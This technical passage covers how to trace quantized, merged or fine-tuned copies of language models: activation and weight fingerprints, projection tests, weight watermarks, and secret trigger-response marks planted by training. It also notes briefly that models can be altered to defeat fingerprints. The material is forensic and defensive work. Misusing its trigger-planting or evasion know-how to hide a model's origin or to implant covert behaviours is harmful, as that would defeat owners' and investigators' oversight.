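Other methods compare activations instead of weights. Activations are the numbers a model produces internally as it processes a prompt. These methods can handle any file the analyst can run, including a GPTQ file. A GGUF file may first need expanding to 16 or 32 bits so that standard software can record its activations.

REEF, published in 2025, runs two models on 200 prompts and records the activations at layer 18. For each model, it makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of prompts. It compares the two tables using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which gives a score of up to 1. Since the tables have one row per prompt, the models can have different widths, and rotating or reordering the activation dimensions doesn't affect the score. REEF treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated.

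Tang and colleagues reported that CKA is statistically biased when there are few prompts and many activations. With 200 prompts and 8,192 activations, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001.

The other problem, that unrelated models score high, remains after the correction. Among seven models from several families, none derived from another, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on the corrected measure, above REEF's threshold of 0.5. When the researchers replaced the weights with random numbers, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Most of the excess therefore seems to come from training, probably because models that learn from similar text represent it similarly. In a larger comparison using the original formula, all 672 unrelated pairs scored above 0.5.

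Other studies have found much lower scores for unrelated models. Zhang, Xu and Zheng compared Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models and got 0.19 to 0.24 with prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but 0.59 to 0.68 with sentences from film reviews. Scores also depend on the reference model. Wang and colleagues found 0.25 between Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B but 0.83 between Mistral 7B and the unrelated Yi-1.5-6B. No fixed threshold can work across such different conditions, so an analyst who uses REEF has to run the same prompts through several unrelated models and score them against the reference.

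TrFP, Tang and colleagues' own method, measures how activations change from one layer to the next. For each prompt and layer, it records three numbers:

- the size of the change that the layer makes, relative to the activations it receives
- the difference between that figure and the one for the previous layer
- the total distance between the current activations and those at the start

TrFP subtracts the average over all prompts from each number so that patterns common to every prompt do not dominate. It then compares the results by cosine similarity. All three numbers depend only on lengths, which rotation and reordering do not change.

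### Results for GPTQ copies

Tang and colleagues compared GPTQ copies of Falcon3-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Qwen3-1.7b with their originals. Their test included AttnDiff (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *ATTNDIFF*, 2026), which changes one word in a prompt, such as "never" to "always", and measures how the model's attention shifts. The table compares the GPTQ copies' scores with those of the 672 unrelated pairs.

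| Method | GPTQ copies | Average of unrelated pairs | Unrelated pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef products | 0.98 to 1.00 for two models, 0.007 for OLMo-2-7b | 0.003 | 100% |
| REEF | 0.73 to 0.85 | 0.728 | 0% |
| AttnDiff | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.751 | 28.6% |
| TrFP | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.248 | 100% |

REEF performs worst here. Its lowest score for a GPTQ copy is about the same as the average for unrelated models, so a score in that range provides almost no information about descent. AttnDiff separates copies from unrelated models more clearly, but its scores for unrelated models are in dispute because the AttnDiff paper reported figures below 0.22. HuRef separates the models very well in two cases and fails completely in the third, OLMo. Rounding is unlikely to be the whole reason, since it hardly affected the other two cases. OLMo's design or the way the software read the file may be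 the cause.

TrFP is the only method in the table that scored all three copies well above unrelated pairs. Its scores still drop more under quantization than those of direct comparison, probably because activations accumulate rounding errors as they pass through the layers, whereas a direct comparison counts each weight's error only once. The test covered only three models, too few to show how low the scores can go, and did not include 2-bit or 3-bit files.

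### Choosing a method for each conversion

The next table compares the main methods for each type of conversion. Numbers are published measurements, and "expected" marks conclusions that follow from the arithmetic. "Unit matching" refers to the two tests by Zhu and colleagues. SELF's figures are distances, so lower values mean the models are more similar.

| Conversion | Direct cosine | Unit matching | SELF and GhostSpec | REEF | TrFP |
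|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | 0.998 (GGUF) | Expected to work | Expected to work | 0.73 to 0.85 (GPTQ) | 0.83 to 0.92 (GPTQ) |
| 2-bit quantization | 0.95 expected | Expected to work | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Rotation by a converter | Fails until undone | Second test expected to work | Expected to work after adjusting for norm values | Expected to work | Expected to work |
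| Shuffled units and dimensions | 0.04 to 0.09 | Second test works on shuffled units | Work | 0.9998 | 0.997 |
| Long further training (Llemma) | 0.51 | Works | SELF 12.7, GhostSpec 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.9995 |
| Merging by averaging (EvoLLM-JP-7B) | 0.999 | Expected to work | SELF 2.1 to 2.2 | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.81 |
| Cutting Llama 2 7B to 1.3 billion weights | 0.02 | First test does not apply | SELF 16.8, GhostSpec 0.89 | 0.57 to 0.97 | 0.89 |

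Dequantization has no row because it adds almost no error. A rebuilt 16-bit file scores practically the same as the quantized file it came from.

Direct comparison is the best place to start with an ordinary GGUF file because it takes little compute, needs no prompts and is hardly affected by quantization. If the score is near zero, the analyst should check the row order, look for signs of rotation and try a method that tolerates rearrangement. A low direct score combined with a high score on singular values or TrFP suggests that the models are related and that the weights were rearranged or rotated. A converter may have done this for ordinary technical reasons. Someone can also alter a model specifically to defeat these methods, and published attacks have succeeded against fingerprints that researchers had considered robust.

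## Telling closely related versions apart after quantization

A file that matches Llama 2 could hold Llama 2 itself, a light fine-tune, an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved during training) or one customer's copy. These versions can differ by less than the rounding error of a 4-bit file, so ordinary similarity scores hardly separate them. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with its Instruct version using four weight fingerprints and found scores between 0.998 and 1.000, even at full precision.

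### A fine-tune that looks like a quantized copy

Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that at 4 bits and below, quantization noise and a light fine-tune give cosine similarities in the same range. The tool also misclassified one of their 16-bit test models, Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, which is a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B and has a similarity of 0.9998 to it. The tool identified the correct parent but classified the model as a quantized copy. When two files use different 16-bit formats, as these do, the tool treats any similarity above 0.999 as a sign of format conversion alone. Bin Adil and Aamir conclude that the tool needs to examine the difference between the models instead of applying a cosine threshold.

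Under the cosine formula, a score of 0.9998 means that fine-tuning changed the weights by about 2% of their size. The 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original, which corresponds to a rounding error of about 6%, about three times the change from fine-tuning.

If somebody quantizes Nous-Hermes to 4 bits, the fine-tuning change and the rounding error add as squares, so the copy would score about 0.9978 against Llama 2. A 4-bit copy of Llama 2 itself would score about 0.9980. Storing a few more tensors in Q6_K could shift the score by more than that difference. Looking for a quantization grid doesn't distinguish the two files either, because both have one.

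### How little later training changes the weights

Nous-Hermes is not an extreme case. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared seven base models with their official instruct versions and found weight changes of 1.2% to 12.7%. It also measured each training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, changed the weights by 9.8%. Preference training then changed them by 0.4%, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, by 0.3%.

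Other reinforcement learning runs changed the weights even less. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, measured a change of about 0.1% in a 14-billion-weight model and about 0.015% in a 32-billion-weight model trained with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights. No weight in either model moved by more than 1% of its tensor's standard deviation, whereas one Q4_K step is about 27% of that standard deviation.

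Many weights do not change in the published 16-bit files, because bfloat16 cannot represent very small changes. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 training steps, although it used a fixed tolerance that *The Path Not Taken* considers unreliable. Checkpoints from neighbouring steps are closer still, with only a small fraction of their bfloat16 weights differing (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, 2026).

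### Projecting the file onto a known difference

An analyst who holds both candidate versions knows exactly how they differ and can look for that difference in the suspect file:

1. Subtract the base from the fine-tune, weight by weight, to get the known difference *d*.
2. Dequantize the suspect file and subtract the base from it to get *x*.
3. Multiply each value in *d* by its counterpart in *x*, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squares of *d*.

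t = Σ dᵢxᵢ / Σ dᵢ²

If the file is a copy of the base, *x* contains only rounding error and *t* should be close to 0. If it is a copy of the fine-tune, *x* also contains the known difference between the fine-tune and the base, and *t* should be close to 1. A value above 0.5 means the file is closer to the fine-tune than to the base.

A 2% change can survive rounding in the average of many weights, even though most individual weights show no trace of it. As *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains, a weight's code changes only if training moves the weight into a different rounding interval. If training raises each of 100 weights by 0.02 standard deviations, with a quantization step of 0.27, about 93 of them keep their old code and about seven move up by a full step. The average increase is still about 0.02 (7.4 × 0.27 / 100).

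The random error in *t* shrinks with the square root of the number of weights. For Nous-Hermes, the rounding error is about 3.2 times the size of the change. Over 500,000 weights, roughly what modelDNA samples from one large tensor, the typical error in *t* is 3.2/√500,000, or 0.0045, so the two possible answers, 0 and 1, are more than 200 typical errors apart.

The table applies this calculation to the measured changes. The last two columns are estimates for a 4-bit copy. The share of changed codes would be lower if training altered only some of the weights.

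| Difference between versions | Relative change | 4-bit codes that change | Signal-to-noise ratio over 500,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and instruct versions (seven pairs) | 1.2% to 12.7% | 4% to 38% | 130 to 1,400 |
| Llama 2 7B and Nous-Hermes | 2% | 6% | 220 |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference training | 0.4% | 1.2% | 45 |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 0.9% | 34 |
| 14-billion-weight model, reinforcement learning | 0.1% | 0.3% | 11 |
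| 32-billion-weight model, reinforcement learning with LoRA | 0.015% | 0.04% | 2 |

Only the LoRA run's effect is too small to detect reliably in a sample of 500,000 weights. Using 5 billion weights would multiply every ratio by 100, more than enough to detect that run too.

Bin Adil and Aamir use similar arithmetic to analyse merges of 16-bit models. They tested their tool on AlphaMonarch-7B, with its true parent and two decoys as candidates. The tool assigned a weight of 1.000 to the parent and about 0 to each decoy.

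### When rounding error is not random

The test assumes that the rounding error is uncorrelated with the known difference. This is reasonable if the base weights are scattered evenly between the grid values, but not if they already lie on the grid. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a base weight of 5.0 that fine-tuning raises to 5.3 and rounding to whole numbers returns to 5. If every base weight were a whole number, rounding would erase every change smaller than 0.5, and *t* would be 0 for both versions.

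When a model is released at low precision, quantizing a fine-tuned version of it can erase much of the difference between the two. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in 8-bit floating point, to adopt a conversational style, and then quantized the result to 8 bits again. Only 54.5% of the weights still differed from the base in the same direction as before quantization. However, the cosine similarity between the weight differences before and after quantization was 0.24, far above chance.

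Choosing the scales to minimize rounding error made the model behave much more like the base. Its style score fell from 1.709 before compression to 0.260 in the worst case, close to the base's 0.215. The chosen scales may have been close to DeepSeek's own, which would have returned many weights to their old values. The similarity in that case was still 0.235, so the weights held clear evidence of fine-tuning even though the model's behaviour showed almost none.

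Running a 4-bit file to see which version it resembles can mislead. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) examined models trained to forget certain material. On average, they retained 21% of that material at full precision but 83% after 4-bit quantization, which made them behave more like their parent models.

The assumption also fails if the quantization step is large compared with the weights. *QUAIL* (2026) tested a 4-bit scheme with a step of 0.268, which is far larger than most weights in a language model. The tested model's weights had changed by an average of 0.00003, and between 99.94% and 100% of the 4-bit codes stayed the same. llama.cpp's steps are much finer because it sets a scale for each small block of weights.

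Analysts can check the assumption by quantizing both candidates in the suspect file's format and running the test on the two copies. One copy should give a value near 0 and the other a value near 1. If both give nearly the same value, the test cannot separate those versions in that format. Analysts must undo any reordering, channel scaling or rotation before running the test.

### Checking a file against the base alone

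Without the fine-tune, the analyst has no known difference to look for but can still check whether the file is a plain copy of the base. Ordinary rounding picks the nearest grid value, so if the file is a copy, each base weight should lie within half a step of the restored weight. The file's scales give the step size, so the check does not require the converter's importance matrix or software version. It should exclude weights with the lowest or highest code, since the quantizer may have clipped values beyond the ends of the grid.

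If the file is a plain copy of Llama 2, almost none of Llama 2's weights should fall outside their intervals. If it is a 4-bit copy of Nous-Hermes, about 6% of them should, or 30,000 in a sample of 500,000. This check follows from the arithmetic of rounding, not from published trials, so it needs testing on files with a known history.

A model can fail the check without having been fine-tuned. An earlier 8-bit quantization would push about 1.5% of the weights outside their intervals. The check doesn't work at all for GPTQ, which adjusts later weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors.

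### Siblings, checkpoints and the direction of descent

The projection test works for any two versions, including two fine-tunes of the same base or two checkpoints from one training run. A value far from both 0 and 1 suggests that the right version is missing from the comparison, or that the file is a merge or an intermediate checkpoint. When Bin Adil and Aamir left AlphaMonarch's true parent out of the candidates, their tool gave a grandparent a weight of 0.44.

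Related training runs can also produce partly similar differences. Altaf compared the strongest directions of change in pairs of fine-tunes, on a scale where 1 means identical and random directions score 0.02 to 0.04. Pairs trained on the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.51, and pairs trained on different kinds of ordinary text or code scored 0.12 to 0.22. A *t* of 0.2 could therefore come from a sibling the analyst has never seen.

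Sometimes an analyst has two related models and doesn't know which is the parent. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, use a third model from the same family to identify it. They take each of the two models in turn, calculate its differences from the other two models, and measure the cosine similarity between those differences. The score is usually near 0 for the parent, because separately trained children tend to differ from it in unrelated directions. It is higher for a child, because both differences include the reverse of the changes made by that child's own training. If the two children changed by equal amounts in unrelated directions, the child's score is 0.71. The model with the lower score is therefore probably the parent. With one third model, the method was right in 95.3% of parent-child decisions in a collection of 176 models.

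Li and colleagues report that the method also tolerates random noise added to the weights and pruning that sets some weights to zero. A variant that compares only the strongest directions of change is more robust than cosine similarity.

At 4 bits the method could fail because rounding error looks like an update. Suppose two children each differ from their parent by 2%, and the analyst has only a 4-bit copy of the parent. By the same arithmetic, the copy would score about 0.9 and each child about 0.2, so the method would misidentify a child as the parent. With an 8-bit copy, the scores would be about 0.06 and 0.69, and the method would identify the parent correctly.

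No one appears to have published an experiment on identifying each of several close versions of a model after 4-bit quantization. The figures here for 4-bit files are calculated, and the nearest test is the 8-bit experiment by Yu and colleagues.

### Which reference models matter

How much quantization hides depends mainly on which reference models the analyst has. Adding distant models to the set does not help, because an original and its quantized copy are almost equally far from any other model, as *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) points out. The analyst needs the exact versions of the close candidates. For example, Altaf found that the fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B has a cosine similarity of 0.00 to the main published version of its supposed base. A checkpoint on a separate branch of the same repository scored 0.995 and is evidently the real parent.

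Suppose Northmoor has March and June versions of its model, which differ by 0.1% after some reinforcement learning. Because the company has both, it can compare them with the leaked 4-bit file. A sample of 500,000 weights from the file should separate the versions by about 11 typical errors, and the whole file should separate them by far more. An investigator who has only Meta's model may be able to show that the file is not a plain copy of it, but cannot know that there are two Northmoor versions. Northmoor itself cannot tell which customer leaked the June version unless it planted a different mark in each customer's copy.

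## Planted marks and behavioural tests after conversion

A developer has to plant its marks before it distributes a model. Mistral, for example, said that the leaked Miqu model had a watermark. A mark is useful only if it survives the changes the converter makes to the file. Most published tests found that 8-bit and 4-bit quantization does little damage to marks, but merging often does more.

Researchers use the word "fingerprint" for both planted marks and a model's natural characteristics. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue et al., 2025) calls the planted kind invasive and the natural kind intrinsic. For an analyst, the main practical difference is what testing for each kind requires.

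| Test | What the analyst examines | What the developer must supply | Can it separate customers' copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights | The numbers in the file | A secret key and, for some methods, the original weights | Yes, if each copy has its own mark |
| Secret trigger and response | The running model's answer to the trigger | The trigger and the expected response | Yes, if each copy has its own mark |
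| Fingerprint from ordinary behaviour | The running model's answers or token probabilities | Nothing if the reference model is public, although one method needs the order of the training data | No |

### Watermarks in the weights

A weight watermark is a message that the developer hides in the numbers themselves. LineageMark, a method from Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, spreads each bit of the message over many weights. In simplified form, it works like this:

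1. A secret key selects a group of weights for each bit and gives every weight in the group a plus or minus sign.
2. To write a 1, the developer shifts the weights slightly until their signed sum is clearly positive. To write a 0, the developer makes the sum clearly negative.
3. To read the bit, an analyst uses the key to find the same weights and signs, adds them up and checks whether the total is above or below zero.

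The analyst needs the key and the weights but not the original model.

Suppose one bit of the mark uses 10,000 weights, and the developer moves each weight by 0.05 standard deviations in the direction of its assigned sign. The average signed weight is then about 0.05, plus or minus about 0.01 from the chance variation found in any model. Quantizing to Q4_K adds a typical error of 0.08 to every weight, but these errors mostly cancel and shift the average by only about 0.0008. Even 2-bit quantization would shift it by about 0.0034.

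LineageMark's message survived 8-bit quantization intact, and more than 90% of it survived 4-bit quantization. A message with a few wrong bits can still be useful, because the probability of matching at least 58 bits of a 64-bit message by chance is about 1 in 200 billion. Wrong bits matter more when the message identifies a customer, because two customers' messages must differ in more bits than the conversion is likely to corrupt.

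A mark in the lowest bits of the weights is much more fragile. Changing the last bit of a bfloat16 weight changes its value by only 0.4% to 0.8%. For a typical weight, one Q4_K step is 35 to 70 times as large, so nobody can read the bit from a 4-bit copy of that weight. The developer could make the mark more durable by repeating each bit across many weights. If the change is about 0.005 standard deviations per weight, averaging over about 2,300 weights would make it three times the typical rounding error in the average. The developer would need the original weights to measure the change.

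A developer can also store a message without changing any values. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a mark that stores the message in the order of a model's internal units. The developer reads it by comparing the suspect weights with the original in each permitted order and choosing the closest match. A model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers can hold 64 bytes this way. Rounding should hardly affect the mark, since a 3-bit copy still has a similarity of about 0.99 to its original when the units are in the right order. Averaging the marked copy with an unmarked sibling model is a bigger problem, because it would combine units that do different jobs and the merged model would probably not work.

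*EmMark* (2024) covers models the developer has already quantized. One way to mark a 4-bit model is to move selected codes up or down by one. Each move changes the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, which is easy to see after dequantization or conversion to 8 bits. A second 4-bit quantization could obscure some of the moves, but a developer who still has the unmarked version should recognize most of them.

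### Secret triggers and responses

A developer plants a trigger mark by training the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can test a running copy without examining its weights.

Triggers vary widely. Instructional Fingerprinting (IF) uses odd instructions with rare words. HashChain uses ten ordinary questions, and the developer derives an answer word from each one with a hash function. The method in *CTCC* (2025) uses a contradiction between two messages. For example, the model gives a fixed response when a user writes that they dislike drinking water and later mentions drinking three bottles that day.

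*CTCC* compares these three methods at different precisions. It also includes ProFLingo, which searches for strange prompts that make an unmodified model behave abnormally. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced the expected response.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Mistral 7B, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
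| HashChain | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| CTCC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ProFLingo | 100 | 100 | 90 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 73.1 |

None of the planted marks was weaker at 4 bits than at 16. HashChain's result on Llama 2 rose and fell by a single trigger. ProFLingo lost more on Mistral, where the percentages are consistent with a drop from 24 to 19 out of 26 prompts.

The difference probably comes from how far the expected token leads the others. A model gives every possible next token a score and, at its most predictable setting, chooses the token with the highest one. Training on a trigger gives the expected token a large lead. With a lead of 8 points, it is about 3,000 times as probable as the runner-up, and a rounding error that shifts the scores by half a point doesn't change which token is chosen. If a prompt gives the expected token a lead of only 0.2 points, the same error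 can put another token first.

Further training can damage planted marks much more than rounding does. HashChain's success rate fell to 0% after fine-tuning on any of three instruction datasets. In the same test, IF failed completely on Llama 2 but kept a success rate of 75% to 100% on Mistral.

A trigger test needs several matches to be convincing. If an unrelated model had a 10% chance of giving the expected answer to each of ten triggers, it would have a 65% chance of matching at least one but only about a 1 in 100 million chance of matching at least nine. A long, arbitrary response is much stronger evidence than a single common word, because an unrelated model is very unlikely to produce it.

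The analyst also has to send the trigger exactly as the developer designed it. When the researchers randomly deleted 5% of the characters, the success rate on Llama 2 fell to 95% for IF, 91% for CTCC, 82% for HashChain and 26% for ProFLingo. A chat template edited during conversion can cause a similar problem. If a trigger fails, the analyst should retry it with the developer's template and tokenizer before concluding that the mark is missing.

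### What "8-bit" means in these tests

Test results for one 8-bit or 4-bit format may not apply to another with the same number of bits. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a study of watermarks in models' written reasoning, simulates 8-bit quantization with a single scale for each tensor, while llama.cpp's 8-bit format, Q8_0, uses one for every 32 weights. If a tensor's largest weight is 20 standard deviations from zero, a single scale gives steps of about 0.16 standard deviations (20/127), which is coarser than llama.cpp's 5-bit format, Q5_K.

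Most tests of planted marks use formats other than GGUF or report only the number of bits. A developer who wants to know whether a mark will survive conversion to Q4_K_M should make that file and test it. Testing an unmarked model in the same format shows how often the test gives a false alarm.

### Marks without a fixed response

Some planted marks appear only as a small statistical tendency. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) describes a mark that does not require the model to give an unusual response. The developer trains the model on 100 ordinary texts, such as news articles, so that it memorizes them. The analyst later measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text and compares it with the probabilities for five versions in which a program has replaced 30% of the tokens. A model that has memorized a text usually assigns the original an unusually high probability.

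Some texts are naturally more predictable than others, so the analyst repeats the measurement on a reference model trained on 1,000 similar texts and subtracts the result. With the threshold set so that at most 5% of unfamiliar texts counted as memorized, EverTracer recognized 97% to 100% of the planted texts in unaltered models. The main experiments cover merging, pruning and further training but not quantization. Quantization should do little harm, because the verdict depends on 100 texts and not on whether one particular token ranks first.

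Other marks affect everything the model writes. The method in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) makes a model slightly favour certain tokens, which the developer can recognize by repeating part of the model's computation on the text. Quantizing a stolen copy changes that computation, but the test still detected the mark in 92.6% of cases at 8 bits and 89.5% at 4 bits for OLMoE, and in 90.9% and 86.4% for a DeepSeek model. An analyst with the leaked file can generate as many texts as necessary, so missing the mark in roughly one text in ten hardly matters.

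The sampling setting matters more for this test. When the models always output the most probable token, the test wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of unwatermarked text. That setting is the natural choice for a trigger test, but an analyst looking for a watermark should sample with some randomness.

### Fingerprints from ordinary behaviour

The most direct evidence on GGUF files comes from LLMPrint, which Hu, Jiang and colleagues designed to recognize models whose developers planted no mark (*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, 2025). Each prompt instructs a model to output a random word and includes a 20-token string that influences the choice between two words of the same kind, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers adjust the string until the base model is slightly more likely to output one word than the other. They repeat this for 300 pairs, and the list of more likely words is the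 fingerprint.

To test a suspect model, the analyst counts how many of the 300 preferences it shares with the base. The threshold for a match is 1.64 standard deviations above the average agreement for 13 unrelated models. If the analyst can see token probabilities, as anyone with the file can, the test takes about 14 seconds on one graphics card. If the analyst can see only the model's text, each question has to be asked 100 times, which takes about 28 minutes.

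Hu and colleagues collected 230 quantized copies of five base models from Hugging Face, all in GGUF format.

| Base model | GGUF copies | Detected from probabilities | Detected from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 64 | 90.6% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69 | 95.7% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63 | 95.2% | 88.9% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

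This adds up to about 214 of the 230 files with probabilities and 204 with text alone. The false positive rate was at most 1.2% for every base model. Two older methods did far worse on the Llama-3-8B files. TRAP detected 79% of the copies but also flagged 59% of the unrelated files, while LLMmap detected 33% of the copies and flagged 56% of the unrelated files.

LLMPrint uses narrow margins because a slight preference is more likely to be peculiar to one model. Rounding will therefore reverse some of the 300 preferences, and the test depends on enough of the others surviving. A single reversal matters less than in a trigger test, but a 2-bit copy could still lose too many preferences. The published results combine all bit widths, so they do not show whether the missed files were the most compressed ones. Hu and colleagues did find that the fine-tuned models they missed had usually lost a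 lot of general ability.

The low false-positive rate also comes from few independent comparisons. The unrelated files were quantized copies of the other four base models, so the 206 files for Llama-3-8B represent only four. A different base model trained on similar data with the same tokenizer might share more preferences. The test also identifies only the base model. It counts every fine-tune of Llama-3-8B as a match, so it could link Northmoor's model to the right family but not identify the June version.

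### Using the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that can identify a particular training run. The test works because language models tend to memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The developer supplies a random sample of training texts with their positions in the run. The analyst measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text, then calculates the rank correlation between probability and position.

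If the developer shuffled the data, an independent model would correlate with that order only by chance, even if it was trained on the same texts. This allows an exact p-value to be calculated. Real correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A sample of 5 million tokens gives about 78,000 pieces of 64 tokens each. Chance alone would then produce a correlation of around 0.0036, and a measured value of 0.02 would be more than five times as large.

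The researchers tested more than 40 models derived from the Pythia and OLMo families, including some made by averaging several fine-tunes. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. A popular Pythia model is documented as trained on the deduplicated version of the data, but its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

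As with unit matching, quantization should not cause false alarms. It may add some noise to the probabilities, which the analyst can offset with a larger sample. The main experiments used models at ordinary precision, so these expectations are based on the design of the test.

Only the developer of a secret model is likely to have its training data in order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result. The test cannot tell one customer's copy from another's, because all the copies come from the same training run.

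### What happens to marks in a merge

Merging by averaging leaves a planted mark with strength roughly proportional to the marked model's share. As that share falls, a trigger can keep working almost perfectly and then fail within a narrow range. For example, if the marked model scored the expected response 8 points above an ordinary answer, the other model scored it 8 points below, and the scores mixed in proportion to the shares, the trigger would work only if the marked model's share were above one half.

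*DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly sharp drops. Its method hides the trigger in a combination of writing style and word choice, such as Shakespearean prose with certain substituted words. The researchers merged marked models with ordinary fine-tunes of the same design using either task arithmetic, which adds up the models' changes in chosen proportions, or TIES, which first drops small changes and resolves conflicts between the rest. The table shows how often the Shakespearean trigger worked, in percent.

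| Share of the marked model | Mistral, task arithmetic | Mistral, TIES | Llama 3, task arithmetic | Llama 3, TIES | Falcon 3, task arithmetic | Falcon 3, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 99 | 87 | 97 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 66 | 94 | 1 | 90 | 77 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 59 | 0 | 78 | 18 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 100 |

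The share alone does not predict whether a trigger will survive. With task arithmetic, the success rate of the mark in Llama 3 fell from 87% to 1% when the share dropped from 0.5 to 0.4. TIES preserved the marks better, and in Falcon 3 the trigger still worked every time at a share of 0.1. This may be because TIES can keep a change at more than its nominal share where the other model changed little.

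HashChain was weaker in all three studies that tested it. In the DNF experiments on Mistral, its marks had largely vanished at a share of 0.5 with task arithmetic and 0.6 with TIES. In the EverTracer experiments, also on Mistral, it was much weaker at 0.7. In *CTCC*, which merged Llama 2 with the mathematics model WizardMath, it failed even at 0.8. The different partners and merge settings may explain the spread, and each result is coarse because it rests on only ten triggers. HashChain's 90% success rate after 4-bit quantization did not predict how well it would survive merging.

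Marks that depend on small statistical differences tolerate merging better, because a weakened signal can still be measured. Xu and colleagues could verify EverTracer's memorized texts even when the marked model's share of the merge was only 0.1. *SEAL* (2025) embeds a message that the developer can read from either a model's internals or its outputs. It reports that merging was its hardest test, but at most 4.1% of the bits in a 256-bit message (about 10 bits) were wrong when read from the outputs.

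Behavioural fingerprints can also survive merging. LLMPrint recognized 64 of 70 merged models from Hugging Face that included Llama-3-8B. Many different people made these merges, so the result is more realistic than a laboratory test that merges Llama-3-8B with one other model, but it doesn't show the smallest share of a merge that LLMPrint can detect.

Some published merging tests do not use a second model. To save computation, *Echoes within the Reasoning* merges the marked model with a copy of itself plus random noise. The copy also contains the mark, so averaging the two keeps the mark at full strength, whereas a real partner with a 30% share would usually reduce it to about 70%. Passing such a test shows that a mark tolerates noise but doesn't establish that it will survive a merge with a different model.

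Leaked merges usually circulate in quantized form, and a mark that survives merging and quantization separately could fail when the two are combined. If merging reduces a trigger's lead from 8 points to 0.2, previously harmless rounding errors can stop the trigger from working. Developers who expect their models to end up in merges should therefore test quantized merges as well.

### Finding out whose copy leaked

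Training a separate mark into each customer's copy would be expensive for a developer with thousands of customers.

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, avoid this by assembling each mark from ready-made parts. Their system, PPMoE, gives each customer a code of digits from 0 to 5, such as 31020501. The developer trains one small weight change for each digit in each position. Eight-digit codes need only 48 such changes, which can form about 1.7 million codes. To prepare a customer's copy, the developer adds the eight changes for its code to the weights, with no further training.

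PPMoE works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. Each position in the code has its own secret trigger, and the digit determines which experts the model chooses when it reads that trigger. The developer can recover the code in three ways:

- run the leaked model on the triggers and record which experts it chooses
- subtract the original weights from the leaked ones and measure which of the 48 changes are present, much like the projection test for closely related versions
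- compare the probabilities of the next token after each trigger, if only the model's outputs are available

In tests on five models, PPMoE identified the right customer in up to 100% of cases from the model's internals and at least 98.8% from its outputs. Accuracy appears to have stayed at 100% under GPTQ quantization from 8 bits down to 2, but it fell to between 4.3% and 11.9% under SpinQuant at 2 bits. Rounding to 2 bits can damage a model so badly that it no longer processes its prompt properly, and a trigger then cannot steer it.

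A group of customers could also average their copies to blur the codes. Liu and colleagues choose the codes with Tardos fingerprinting, a method designed to expose at least one member of such a group if the group is not too large.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, took another approach to the cost problem. They trained a separate network that reads a description of a trigger and a response (such as a customer's ID) and produces the weight change to plant them. On 15 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the marks worked for 96% to 100% of 300 descriptions at 32 bits and for 94.3% to 100% at 8 bits. The main tests did not go below 8 bits.

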